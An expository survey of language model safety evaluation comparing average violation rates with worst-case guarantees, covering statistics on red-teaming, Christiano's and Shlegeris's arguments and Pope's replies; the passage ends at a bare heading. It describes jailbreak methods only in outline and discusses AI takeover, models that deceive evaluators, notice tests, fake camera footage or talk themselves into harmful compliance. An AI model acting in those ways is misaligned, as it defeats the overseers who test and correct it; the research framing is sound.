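# Average-case violation rates and worst-case guarantees for language model safety

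## What a violation rate measures and what a worst-case guarantee would promise

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in reply. The companies that release these models set rules for what the replies may contain and, when a model works as an agent that can run commands or send messages, for what it may do. One rule might forbid giving instructions for making a nerve agent, and another might forbid deleting a user's files without permission. A violation is an output or action that a person or an automated grader judges to break a stated rule. The automated grader is usually a second language model given a written description of the rule.

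There are two common ways to describe how well a model keeps such rules. An average-case measure gives the share of outputs that break them when the prompts resemble ordinary use. A worst-case measure concerns whichever possible input the model handles worst. The two can differ greatly, and researchers disagree about which a developer should have to establish before releasing a model.

### Two sources of chance

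Chance affects a model's behavior through both the prompt and the answer. A developer does not know what the next user will type. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same unchanged model can therefore refuse a prompt on one try and fully comply with it on the next.

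Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, isolate the second kind of chance: they hold one prompt fixed and ask how likely a harmful answer to it is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call that quantity the elicitation probability. For a prompt x,

p(x) = the probability that one sampled answer to x is a violation.

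The direct way to estimate p(x) is to sample many answers to x and count the violations. Jones and colleagues found many prompts for which p(x) is above zero but below 0.01. Some were jailbreaks, inputs crafted to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. These had looked like failed attempts because the model refused them on most tries.

The violation rate brings in the other kind of chance. Let D be a probability distribution over prompts, in effect a list of every possible prompt with the chance that it comes next. Then

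r = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D,

which is the mean of the elicitation probabilities, each weighted by how often its prompt turns up. A violation rate with no D attached has no meaning. The same model has one rate on homework questions and another on questions about explosives.

In practice D is a sample of real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI measures the rate for a model it has not yet released. The team takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the replies that a grader flags. The sample left out business customers, developers using the API, and every conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic. Rates for a single released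 model also often varied more from week to week than they changed between that model and its successor, though updates to the model's standing instructions may account for some of this.

A violation rate depends as much on the definition of a violation as on the traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports results from sampling 100 answers to each of 90 risky prompts from two fairly small open models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B. When only harmful answers counted as violations, Gemma's rate was about four times GPT-OSS's (5.4% against 1.3%). Also counting answers that merely failed to refuse raised the ratio to eleven. Counting gibberish as well, which GPT-OSS produced and Gemma almost never did, lowered it to two and a half.

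### From the average to the worst case

An average hides how the values of p(x) spread out. Jones and colleagues, who want to forecast large deployments from small tests, describe the upper end of the spread, the tail, with a threshold Q(n) that only the top 1/n of prompts reach:

Pr[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n.

Q(100) is the value of p(x) that one prompt in a hundred matches or exceeds, and Q(1,000,000) is the one-in-a-million value. The maximum of p(x) over n prompts varies from batch to batch, and Q(n) gives its rough size. They also compute an aggregate risk, the chance that n prompts, with one answer each, yield at least one violation. This is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)), and it can be high even when every p(x) is low.

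All of these still depend on D, but the supremum of p(x) over a set S of inputs does not. It is the smallest number that p(x) does not exceed for any x in S, and an input counts in full even if no ordinary user would ever type it. Since vocabularies and prompt lengths are finite, some input attains the supremum, but there are too many inputs to find it by enumeration. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and current models accept prompts thousands of times as long.

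A worst-case guarantee is a justified statement that p(x) ≤ δ for every x in S, where δ is zero or some stated small number. Anyone offering a guarantee has to specify S. It could be every prompt up to a certain length, or only the prompts that differ from a given one by up to five changed words, which would make the guarantee far weaker. The justification has to cover members of S that nobody has tried, so it needs a proof or something equivalent.

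A worst-case guarantee is valuable because it holds however the inputs are chosen from S. If the guarantee has bound δ, someone who makes N attempts has at most an Nδ chance of getting a violation, even if they choose each input based on all the earlier answers. A violation rate r supports the corresponding bound, Nr, only while the prompts keep coming from D. When δ is above zero, the number of attempts still matters, and a bound of one in a million offers little protection against someone who can make a million attempts.

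### Two models with the same violation rate

Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of violating on every prompt. Model B always violates on a set of prompts that makes up 0.1% of the traffic in D, and never violates on the others. Both models have a violation rate of 0.1%.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one violation in 1,000 random prompts | 63% | 63% |
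| Q(100) | 0.001 | 0 |
| Q(10,000) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Highest p(x) over all prompts | 0.001 | 1 |
| Chance that a prompt which has just produced a violation does so again | 0.1% | 100% |

The two models are interchangeable for a person who asks one question, and for an operator who counts violations over a million varied prompts and should expect about a thousand from either. They differ when prompts repeat. Suppose a thousand companies each build one fixed prompt into a product and send it 10,000 times a day. If the prompts are typical of D, every company using model A sees about ten violations a day. With model B, 999 of the companies can expect never to see a violation, and the remaining one can expect a violation every time it sends its prompt.

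The two models are very different for someone looking for violations. Model A has no weak spot, so each violation takes about a thousand tries to find. With model B, the first violation also takes about a thousand tries if the searcher draws prompts at random from D. After that, the searcher or anyone else with a copy of the prompt can produce another violation in a single try. If B's bad prompts share a feature, such as a rare language or an odd format, a searcher who guesses that feature will find the first violation much sooner.

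A test that samples one answer per prompt cannot distinguish A from B, because each new prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a flagged answer in both cases, so the results have the same distribution. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), a paper on estimating many unknown probabilities at once, shows more generally that with t observations of each item, the distribution of the data depends only on the first t moments of the probabilities, which are the means of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. One answer per prompt therefore gives information only about the mean of p. Two answers also give information about the mean of p², which is one in a million for A and one in a thousand for B. If a tester gives each model the same 10,000 prompts twice, about ten prompts will fail both times on B, and almost certainly none will on A.

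Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and tests that sample only a few answers per prompt don't show where. Broadwater scored four models on three answers per prompt, at the setting with the least randomness, and then sampled 100 answers to each of the same prompts. The share of prompts with no observed failure fell for every model, and models that had scored similarly on the first test differed more on the second.

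Developers sometimes blur the two kinds of chance in their reports. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four of the prompts it found at least one answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. Readers can use these figures to calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. They can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't include the number of bad answers among the 1,640 sampled.

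### What a clean test shows

Many safety tests end with no violations at all. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from D, samples one answer to each, and finds nothing. If the true rate is r, the chance of that outcome is (1 − r)ⁿ. A rate of zero fits the result best, but so many other rates fit it nearly as well that the useful question is how high r could be. The usual answer is the rate u at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

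(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, u is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medicine in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero to use it, and said it is good for n above 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form for any error level α, 1 − α^(1/n), and note that an investigator can solve it for n before a trial begins to find how large the trial must be.

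That exact form is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k violations in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the value of u at which the probability of k or fewer violations is α. Some authors, including Nazeri and colleagues, also want a lower limit, so they split the error equally between the two. Their upper limit after a test with no violations is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. A reader comparing two published limits should check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

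Lower limits require many more trials. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful requests hold only 100 to 500 prompts. A run with no violations on one of those sets gives a limit between 3% and 0.6%. A limit of one in a million needs about three million trials without a violation, and a limit of one in a billion needs about three billion, which would take 95 years at one trial per second. Williams and colleagues note that, with their own method, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears is a little under 10%.

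Kaur examines how much evidence a clean result provides. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a true violation rate of 1% on such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time, so a clean run does almost nothing to rule out that rate.

An upper limit on the violation rate is a poor substitute for an estimate. After 1,000 trials without a violation, the limit is 0.3%, and a planner who multiplies it by a million expected conversations will prepare for 3,000 violations when the true number may be ten. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can make later predictions and decisions worse. They recommend that analysts state their prior beliefs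 about the rate and update them on the data, which is sound advice when those beliefs have a basis, but beliefs about a new model's rarest failures often have none.

The rule of three also depends on assumptions that safety tests tend to violate, including that results are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses the first variant will probably refuse the rest. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

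A second assumption is that the tester fixed n in advance. Developers tend to repair what they find, test again and stop when the results look good, and a limit meant for a fixed n then loses its stated confidence. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, assuming the developer can deal with the kinds already seen. This limit holds however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops, but it still applies only to inputs from a deployment distribution.

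Agents add a complication because a person or a program can let them try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with several steps. The evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step, run it a few times there, and record no successes. How much this shows depends on whether the agent must start over after a failure in deployment. With k steps, each of small success probability p, an agent that must start over after every failure finishes within B attempts with probability about Bpᵏ. An agent that keeps its progress finishes with probability about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which is far larger. For four steps and ten runs without a success at each, the record is enough to certify a completion risk of at most 1% for 169 attempts if the agent must start over, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume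 that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

The most important assumption is that the test prompts come from D, the distribution that the claim concerns. Kaur illustrates why with a model that violates only in a region of prompts that the test distribution almost never reaches and the deployment distribution almost always does. The test can find no violations even though nearly every user gets one. Without an argument linking the two distributions, no number of clean trials on one limits the violation rate on the other. The prompts tried by someone searching for bad inputs also follow their own distribution.

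### What red-teaming shows

Red-teaming means searching for failures. The searcher may be a person skilled at persuading models, a second language model that writes prompts, or a program that swaps tokens until the model stops refusing. All three select inputs for their effect on the model.

Once a red team finds a prompt x that produces a violation, it knows that p(x), the probability of a violation on that prompt, is above zero, and it can estimate p(x) by repeated sampling. The worst-case probability over any set of prompts that contains x is at least p(x). For prompts on which ordinary sampling returns only refusals, Nazeri and colleagues build part of the tree of possible answers, steer the construction toward harmful branches, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they reach. The total is a proven lower bound on p(x), and it remains valid even if the search for branches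 is guesswork.

A failure may exist even if a search doesn't find it. Jones and colleagues note that a program that optimizes for a failure can miss one because it searches the wrong kind of input, or because it settles on a prompt that is merely better than similar prompts. They also note that optimization can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Someone concerned with average use can reasonably ignore those failures, but someone concerned with the worst case can't, because the failure will occur if even one person searches for the prompt and finds it.

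A failed search is still some evidence that a model lacks the flaw, and Kaur shows how to measure the strength of that evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that the red team's procedure succeeds against a model that has the flaw, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall ninefold. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, they fall by only a third, because the procedure usually succeeds against acceptable models too. To learn q₁, the red team has to run the same procedure on a model known to have the flaw, and almost no laboratory reports such a figure. A hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each builds on the reply to the last.

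Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts by a stated attack, under a stated budget, that produce a violation. The rate depends heavily on the budget. Against model A, an attack that allows one sampled answer per attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the same attack with a thousand sampled answers per attempt succeeds 63% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. Technical settings also affect the rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a program that searches for effective strings of tokens, against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across settings that a careful researcher might have picked.

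A developer can thus measure a violation rate, although the size of the test limits how low a rate it can detect. A search for the worst case can find violations worse than those already known, but it cannot show that no worse ones exist. Two questions remain. The first is which measure matters for which danger, since inputs arise differently when an ordinary user meets a stray bad answer, when a person hunts for weapons instructions, and when a model picks its own moment to act against its developers. The second is whether a developer who has reduced the violation rate to one in a million has learned anything about the prompt that someone will deliberately search for.

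## The case for demanding worst-case guarantees

If a help-desk model gives one harmful answer in a million, its operator can apologize and fix the cause. But people who demand worst-case guarantees are thinking of failures that would leave nobody able to fix anything. Paul Christiano made the case for such guarantees in a February 2018 essay. He had helped invent the standard method of training language models on human judgments of their answers, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment nonprofit.

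### Failures that nobody can undo

Christiano argued that a powerful system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anyone can step in. Good average performance on the training distribution, meaning the inputs the model learned from, does not rule this out, because the model might still fail with small probability on similar inputs, or fail often on kinds of input absent from training. He therefore wanted systems that never fail too badly, whatever the input distribution.

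Lowering the average violation rate can make rare mistakes acceptably unlikely without a worst-case guarantee. If a system makes ten million consequential decisions a year and one in a billion is an irreversible mistake, the chance of such a mistake in a given year is about 1%. If that is too high, a lower average rate would reduce the risk. Unfamiliar inputs are a harder problem because the measured rate does not cover them. Christiano was not very worried about most errors of this kind. In an online exchange with critics, he wrote that if the inputs change and the model does badly, its developers can retrain it on the new inputs and repeat as needed. But retraining would not work if the model's mistake disabled whatever would have corrected it.

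Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, had already framed this worry as a learning problem. He calls an event a catastrophe if it is so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. A judge can decide whether a given transcript is catastrophic. During training, the developers can consult the judge, even about transcripts they have made up. Once the agent acts in the world, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. Christiano measures the result by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward earned if none occurs.

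The judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and ones it should have been able to handle. Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge evaluates only outcomes, some environments will end in disaster however the agent behaves. The judge therefore has to evaluate the agent's decisions, so the guarantee covers only disasters that the agent could have known it was causing.

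None of this replaces the average. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows Christiano in asking that a model always behave acceptably and also earn a high reward on average. One of the critics in the online exchange wrote the combined aim as a formula:

V(π) = E[f(o, π(o))] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here π is the model's policy, o is an observation, f scores how useful the response is, and c scores how catastrophic it is. The first term averages over some distribution of observations, while the second takes the worst observation, however rare.

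In November 2026, Christiano, who had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and that people who wanted to stop them would be unable to. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continue without precautions that slow them down. These figures are one researcher's judgment. They are relevant to how valuable a guarantee would be, but they don't show whether anyone can get one.

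### Malign and benign failures

Christiano does not ask for a model that never errs, and he distinguishes between what he calls benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system keeps working competently, but toward an unintended goal. Like a hole in a computer network's defenses or human incompetence, a benign failure can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but it does not push events in any consistent direction. Malign failures consistently favor whatever goals such systems tend to pursue when they fail, at the expense of what people value.

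Christiano limited the demand to malign failures. He thought that eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but that malign ones might be avoidable even in the worst case because the requirement is looser. Unlike a model that must label every conceivable photograph correctly, a model that must not attack its own training process doesn't have to find the right answer for each input. It only has to avoid a certain class of actions, and on a strange input it can do almost anything else, including nothing. Christiano hoped that a model could leave a very wide margin around such actions without becoming much worse at its work, and that developers could find a way to train for that margin.

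This restriction leaves out most of the failures red teams look for. When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the harmful purpose is the user's, so the failure is benign in Christiano's sense however much harm results. Anyone who wants a guarantee against jailbreaks needs a separate argument for it.

The line between a benign error and competent pursuit of the wrong goal is not always sharp. In an example from the 2018 essay, a system predicts what a person prefers and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks benign, but the search turns it into a strategy that competently pursues the wrong goal. Christiano hoped to sharpen the line by aiming for corrigible systems, which let people correct them and shut them off, instead of systems that try to bring about the best outcome. He called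 this hope highly speculative.

One critic doubted that anyone can separate catastrophes from the rest of a system's work. An AI that helps to prevent a nuclear war makes many small decisions. A vote among several copies can compensate for a few unrelated mistakes, but mistakes that all come from one wrong belief will err in the same direction and add up. Christiano responded by narrowing his aim again, this time to the failures of systems that are not trying to do the right thing. He treated other desirable qualities, such as predictability, as separate problems.

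### Why searching changes the odds

A second argument for worst-case guarantees comes from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave and that a billion inputs arrive every second. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, no bad one will arrive before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one.

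The security expert in the dialogue adds that "the optimization part" matters more than the adversary. Any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. She recommends removing assumptions instead of blocking attacks one at a time. A programmer who encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key still assumes nobody will find the key. If the computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the system won't accept as the password, a thief who reads the file still can't log in. By the same reasoning, developers should not build an AI that searches for ways to hurt them and then count on having blocked every way it might find.

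Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, gave the argument a purely statistical form. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a three in 100,000 chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million such numbers will almost certainly exceed 4. In another of his examples, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the one farthest from 0.499 is kept. With ten draws, that number may lie near either end. With a million, it will almost certainly lie next to 1, and if the rule changes to "farthest from 0.501", it will lie next to 0. As selection gets stronger, a small error in the target goes from hardly mattering to determining the result.

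*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how the same thing could happen to a planning system. The system predicts what its cameras will show under each plan, people rate some of the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan it expects people to rate highest. Some plans secretly take control of the cameras and make them show false footage. This footage can look much better than any real future, so a thorough search selects one of those plans even though nobody built the system to deceive. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually, but far from certain.

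Garrabrant called certainty an impossibly high standard, and asked developers for a deep formal understanding of their systems, like the one engineers have of steam engines, rather than proof that the systems are safe. One reader of his essay objected that searching makes odd cases important only if they are the best solutions to the problem, or if ignoring them leaves something to exploit. Only some problems meet either condition, so the argument has to be made separately for each problem.

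Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, applied the argument to tools for looking inside models. If prison guards watch one office block, they can make the prisoners there do useful work, but prisoners planning a tunnel will dig it from the next block. Likewise, understanding part of a model can make the model more useful without making it secure, because harmful reasoning may move to a part that nobody yet understands. Shah replied that developers should avoid building powerful adversaries. They would then need very low failure rates, but not security against a determined opponent. Defenders of MIRI's position shared that aim but thought it much harder to achieve, because they believed any powerful search ends up among extreme cases, with or without hostile intent. Shah expected real systems to learn common sense and caution from people, which would keep the systems away from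 most extremes.

### When a possible failure becomes a likely one

People can easily confuse the claim that a search will find the bad case with the claim that the bad case will happen even without one. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, noticed himself making a similar mistake. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes the reasons a person might have for expecting the worst.

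One reason to demand worst-case guarantees is that an AI could be working against the people who check it. If ten smart people review such an AI's proposed actions, it hardly helps that only a tiny fraction of possible actions are harmful, because the AI is searching for harmful actions they will overlook and needs only one. It could also exploit the difference between tests and real use. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior.

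Another reason is that most of the available options are bad, even though nothing is selecting for harm. Some researchers argue that training will probably produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because there are more ways for training to arrive at such a model than at a sound one. This argument depends on what proportion of the possible models are sound. Shlegeris notes that if half the models training might find were sound, there would be a 50% chance of getting one.

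Unless an opponent can find a bad input, its existence doesn't show that it will occur. Without an opponent, the question is how common the bad inputs are. Shlegeris suggests that how to answer the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched depends on whether there is an opponent. If there is, one can grant that the harmful action is strange and point out that something is searching for strange actions. Otherwise, the two sides should argue about what the distribution looks like.

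Several familiar arguments hold up well under this test. If motivated people are looking for a jailbreak that is not too hard to find, developers should expect them to find it. Closing nine of ten escape routes achieves little against a model that is trying to escape. Other arguments do badly. If a red team found a jailbreak prompt after a week of work, that is weak evidence that ordinary users will stumble on it. A deceptive model could pass every evaluation, but that is no reason to expect one. Training is not an adversary, so what matters is how often it produces such a model.

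Training optimizes hard for high scores, so if a flaw raises the score, perhaps because the model has learned to fool its grader, training will favor that flaw about as reliably as an adversary would. It does not favor flaws that have no effect on the score.

Shlegeris also gives reasons for studying the worst case that don't depend on predicting that it will happen. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, since a method that works under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening. Christiano uses the worst case in this way in his research. He rejects any training method for which he can tell a plausible story that ends with a model strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction, without predicting that the story will come true. His worst case covers possible facts about how neural networks learn, as well as possible inputs.

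### Three routes to a guarantee

Christiano's 2018 essay proposed three existing techniques from fields in which he described himself as an outsider. He thought all three were much more likely to work if the overseer judging the model was significantly smarter than the model. He hoped to achieve this by giving human overseers AI assistants.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developers train the model on whatever the adversary finds. *Learning with catastrophes* describes an idealized version in which the developers run the agent in every possible environment before each episode. If any run ends in catastrophe, they add its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This process provably terminates for a competent learner, but searching all environments takes exponential time. A practical version replaces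 the search with a second model that acts as the environment and is rewarded for each catastrophe it causes. The agent proceeds to a real episode only after this adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row.

An adversary will miss some failures. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that pace, the adversary finds 24 failures in a year and only 34 in a thousand years, while the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, produces others. He proposes making the adversary's job easier. Developers could let it alter some of the model's internal computation as well as the inputs. They could also count it as a success if the adversary gets the model to think in a way that looks likely to lead to catastrophe under other conditions.

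The goal of verification is to prove mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, and nobody knows how to define "badly" exactly. Christiano thought the proofs might become feasible if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and tried to prove only an undemanding property. One of his suggestions for defining bad behavior was to use a slow but reliable model of the overseer as the standard. This model could be slow because developers would need it only during verification, not each time the system runs.

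The remaining route is transparency, which means looking inside a model to see how it arrives at its behavior. Christiano imagines aliens who train humans to do mathematics. Tests might convince the aliens that humans faithfully solve any problem they receive. But if the aliens looked inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would act very differently at the first chance of escape.

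Restricting the goal to malign failures helps transparency most. A malign failure takes intelligence, which a model gets from training. Training would not have made a part of the network capable if that part never did anything on the training inputs. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the network that are active during training, but under conditions that make them behave badly. If this is right, developers can study what happens inside the model on real training data instead of considering every possible input. Christiano went further, suggesting that a model that would turn malign under some condition must, in some sense, be testing for that condition during training.

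The claim about machinery is persuasive, but the next step in the argument depends on what causes the failure. A model that behaves well only while it expects punishment has a reason to keep checking whether the threat is still there. But a model might instead fail because an unfamiliar input directs its otherwise sound planning toward a wrong goal. That model need not have been checking for anything, and its planning would have looked ordinary in training because it was used for ordinary tasks.

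Christiano warned against using transparency to spot failures in advance and train them away. Many rounds of this selection may remove the failures developers can understand and leave the ones they can't. He advised developers to treat even one visible potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they have great faith in their methods.

### Knowing that a model meets the standard

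Shah agreed that good worst-case performance would be valuable but doubted that anyone could have strong reasons to believe they had achieved it. An adversary has to find every way a model could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. With enough help, an adversary might find them all, but the developers would have no strong argument that it had. Verification needs a specification that nobody can write. If developers use verification only to transfer trust from one model to another, they have to consult a resource-intensive overseer repeatedly, and Shah guessed that a guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Transparency tools might fail to show every problem in a form that people understand.

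In reply, Christiano argued that a specification that takes a lot of resources to consult should only somewhat increase the resources needed for verification. The number of consultations might also stay manageable if the task is hard enough to take up almost all of the model's capacity and the property is easy, meaning that some model near any given model has it. Shah accepted that his guess was not a clear obstruction. He had also read the transparency argument as assuming that models cannot generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano said he meant only that the intelligent parts of a model have to do something on that data, and Shah said this made sense. But Christiano did not answer the point about knowing that a search has found everything. Without that knowledge, a developer knows only that the model has passed its tests.

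Commenters on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* had a related dispute about whether worst-case guarantees are possible in machine learning. A researcher whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions argued that they usually make a problem impossible. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible worlds, so a guarantee of good predictions has to assume something about the world. Another commenter replied that it depends on the goal. Good predictions can't be guaranteed in the worst case, this commenter said, but low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of some set of strategies, is a sensible worst-case goal. Building a robot that does not deliberately murder its owner might be another, though the commenter said its feasibility remained to be seen.

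Safety researchers often assumed that AI systems would become robust to attack as their general ability improved, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI. Yet both superhuman game-playing systems and large language models proved highly vulnerable. However, an attack that makes a Go program blunder exposes incompetence, and Christiano had never asked for a guarantee against incompetence.

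By 2021 Christiano was asking for less than a proof. He saw a 25% to 50% chance of finding a training method that appears to work and for which there is no plausible story of how it leads to a deceptive model. Even for such a method, he expected the supporting evidence to be at best some convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to think of such a story. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the more modest problem of estimating how often catastrophic inputs occur when they are too rare for any search to find one.

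## The case that good average behavior is enough

Some alignment researchers accept that a determined person can find a prompt that makes almost any model misbehave, but still think demanding worst-case guarantees is a mistake. They think such prompts are weak evidence of how a model will behave when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. They expect good behavior in ordinary use to carry over to more capable systems.

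### Training is not an opponent

In a 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, Quintin Pope, who studies how learning processes give rise to values, put the chance of doom at around 5% and objected to treating alignment as a branch of computer security. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks on a network will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, does not adapt in this way. If a training method produces a model with human-compatible values 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less likely to work the next time. Pope called such a method very close to a full solution.

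Pope's 99% is a share of trained models, not of answers. A method could meet his standard even if every model it produced failed on a few prompts. A model that answers 99.9% of ordinary prompts acceptably, meanwhile, might have bad values that those prompts never reveal. His argument supports the conclusion that a low violation rate is enough only if good answers to ordinary prompts are strong evidence of good values.

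Pope also thought that machine learning was too strange for intuitions from other fields to carry over. Swapping two neighboring layers of a network barely harms it, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it. Engineers can double the size of a model without changing anything else, and it will probably still train. These examples suggest that networks tolerate arbitrary changes, but they don't settle how well networks withstand changes chosen for their effect. The argument from computer security is about inputs chosen that way.

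Pope replied that people also fail when inputs are chosen to make them behave badly. Some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion would make any human behave badly, however moral, and nobody concludes that all humans have bad values. Pope thought it mattered more whether a system moves toward or away from the inputs that would corrupt it. People take steps to avoid being tortured, and an AI that knew it was vulnerable to certain inputs could avoid them too. He gave GPT-4 an invented hospital scenario that involved cameras and inputs of this kind. In about a fifth of its answers, the model objected that it couldn't control the cameras. In the rest, it said it would switch them off about half the time and almost always said it would alert the staff. Pope had adjusted the scenario to get usable answers, and he described the preference they showed as weak. The answers are also only statements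 about what the model would do.

He conceded that some users of a deployed model search for inputs that break it, and that ChatGPT's good conduct "quickly fails against a clever prompter". He also agreed that a sufficiently bad alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. But he argued that this future AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to sabotage the research meant to prevent it. Like Shah, he wanted researchers to avoid creating hostile systems instead of trying to withstand them.

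In the comments, Pope said that researchers should be working out how to build an AI that doesn't game its developers' specifications. He thought the field had made enormous progress on this, mostly by starting with models pretrained on large amounts of text. From a small set of examples, a model with little pretraining tends to learn an accidental pattern that fits them, while one with more tends to learn the intended rule. A critic agreed that the laws of training aren't trying to trick anyone but doubted that this helps much. Training searches for a program that scores well on the data and scoring rule the developers supply. The critic expected most choices of data and scoring rule not to produce an aligned AI, and so thought developers need a security mindset when they make those choices, before training starts. Pope and his critic thus disagree about how often training goes wrong. As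 Shlegeris's distinction suggests, this is a question about proportions, so showing that a bad outcome is possible doesn't settle it.

Another commenter questioned Pope's remark that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself". That may be true of a chatbot, but an agent with a lasting goal would often achieve more of it by getting around its own restrictions. If developers corrected every case they noticed, they would favor agents that did this undetected. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a mild version in models that had received only harmless training in reasoning. In their written reasoning, these models recognize that a request is harmful, then justify fulfilling it anyway. A user still has to make the harmful request, but doesn't have to devise a clever prompt, because the model produces the justification itself.

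### Who is in control during a jailbreak

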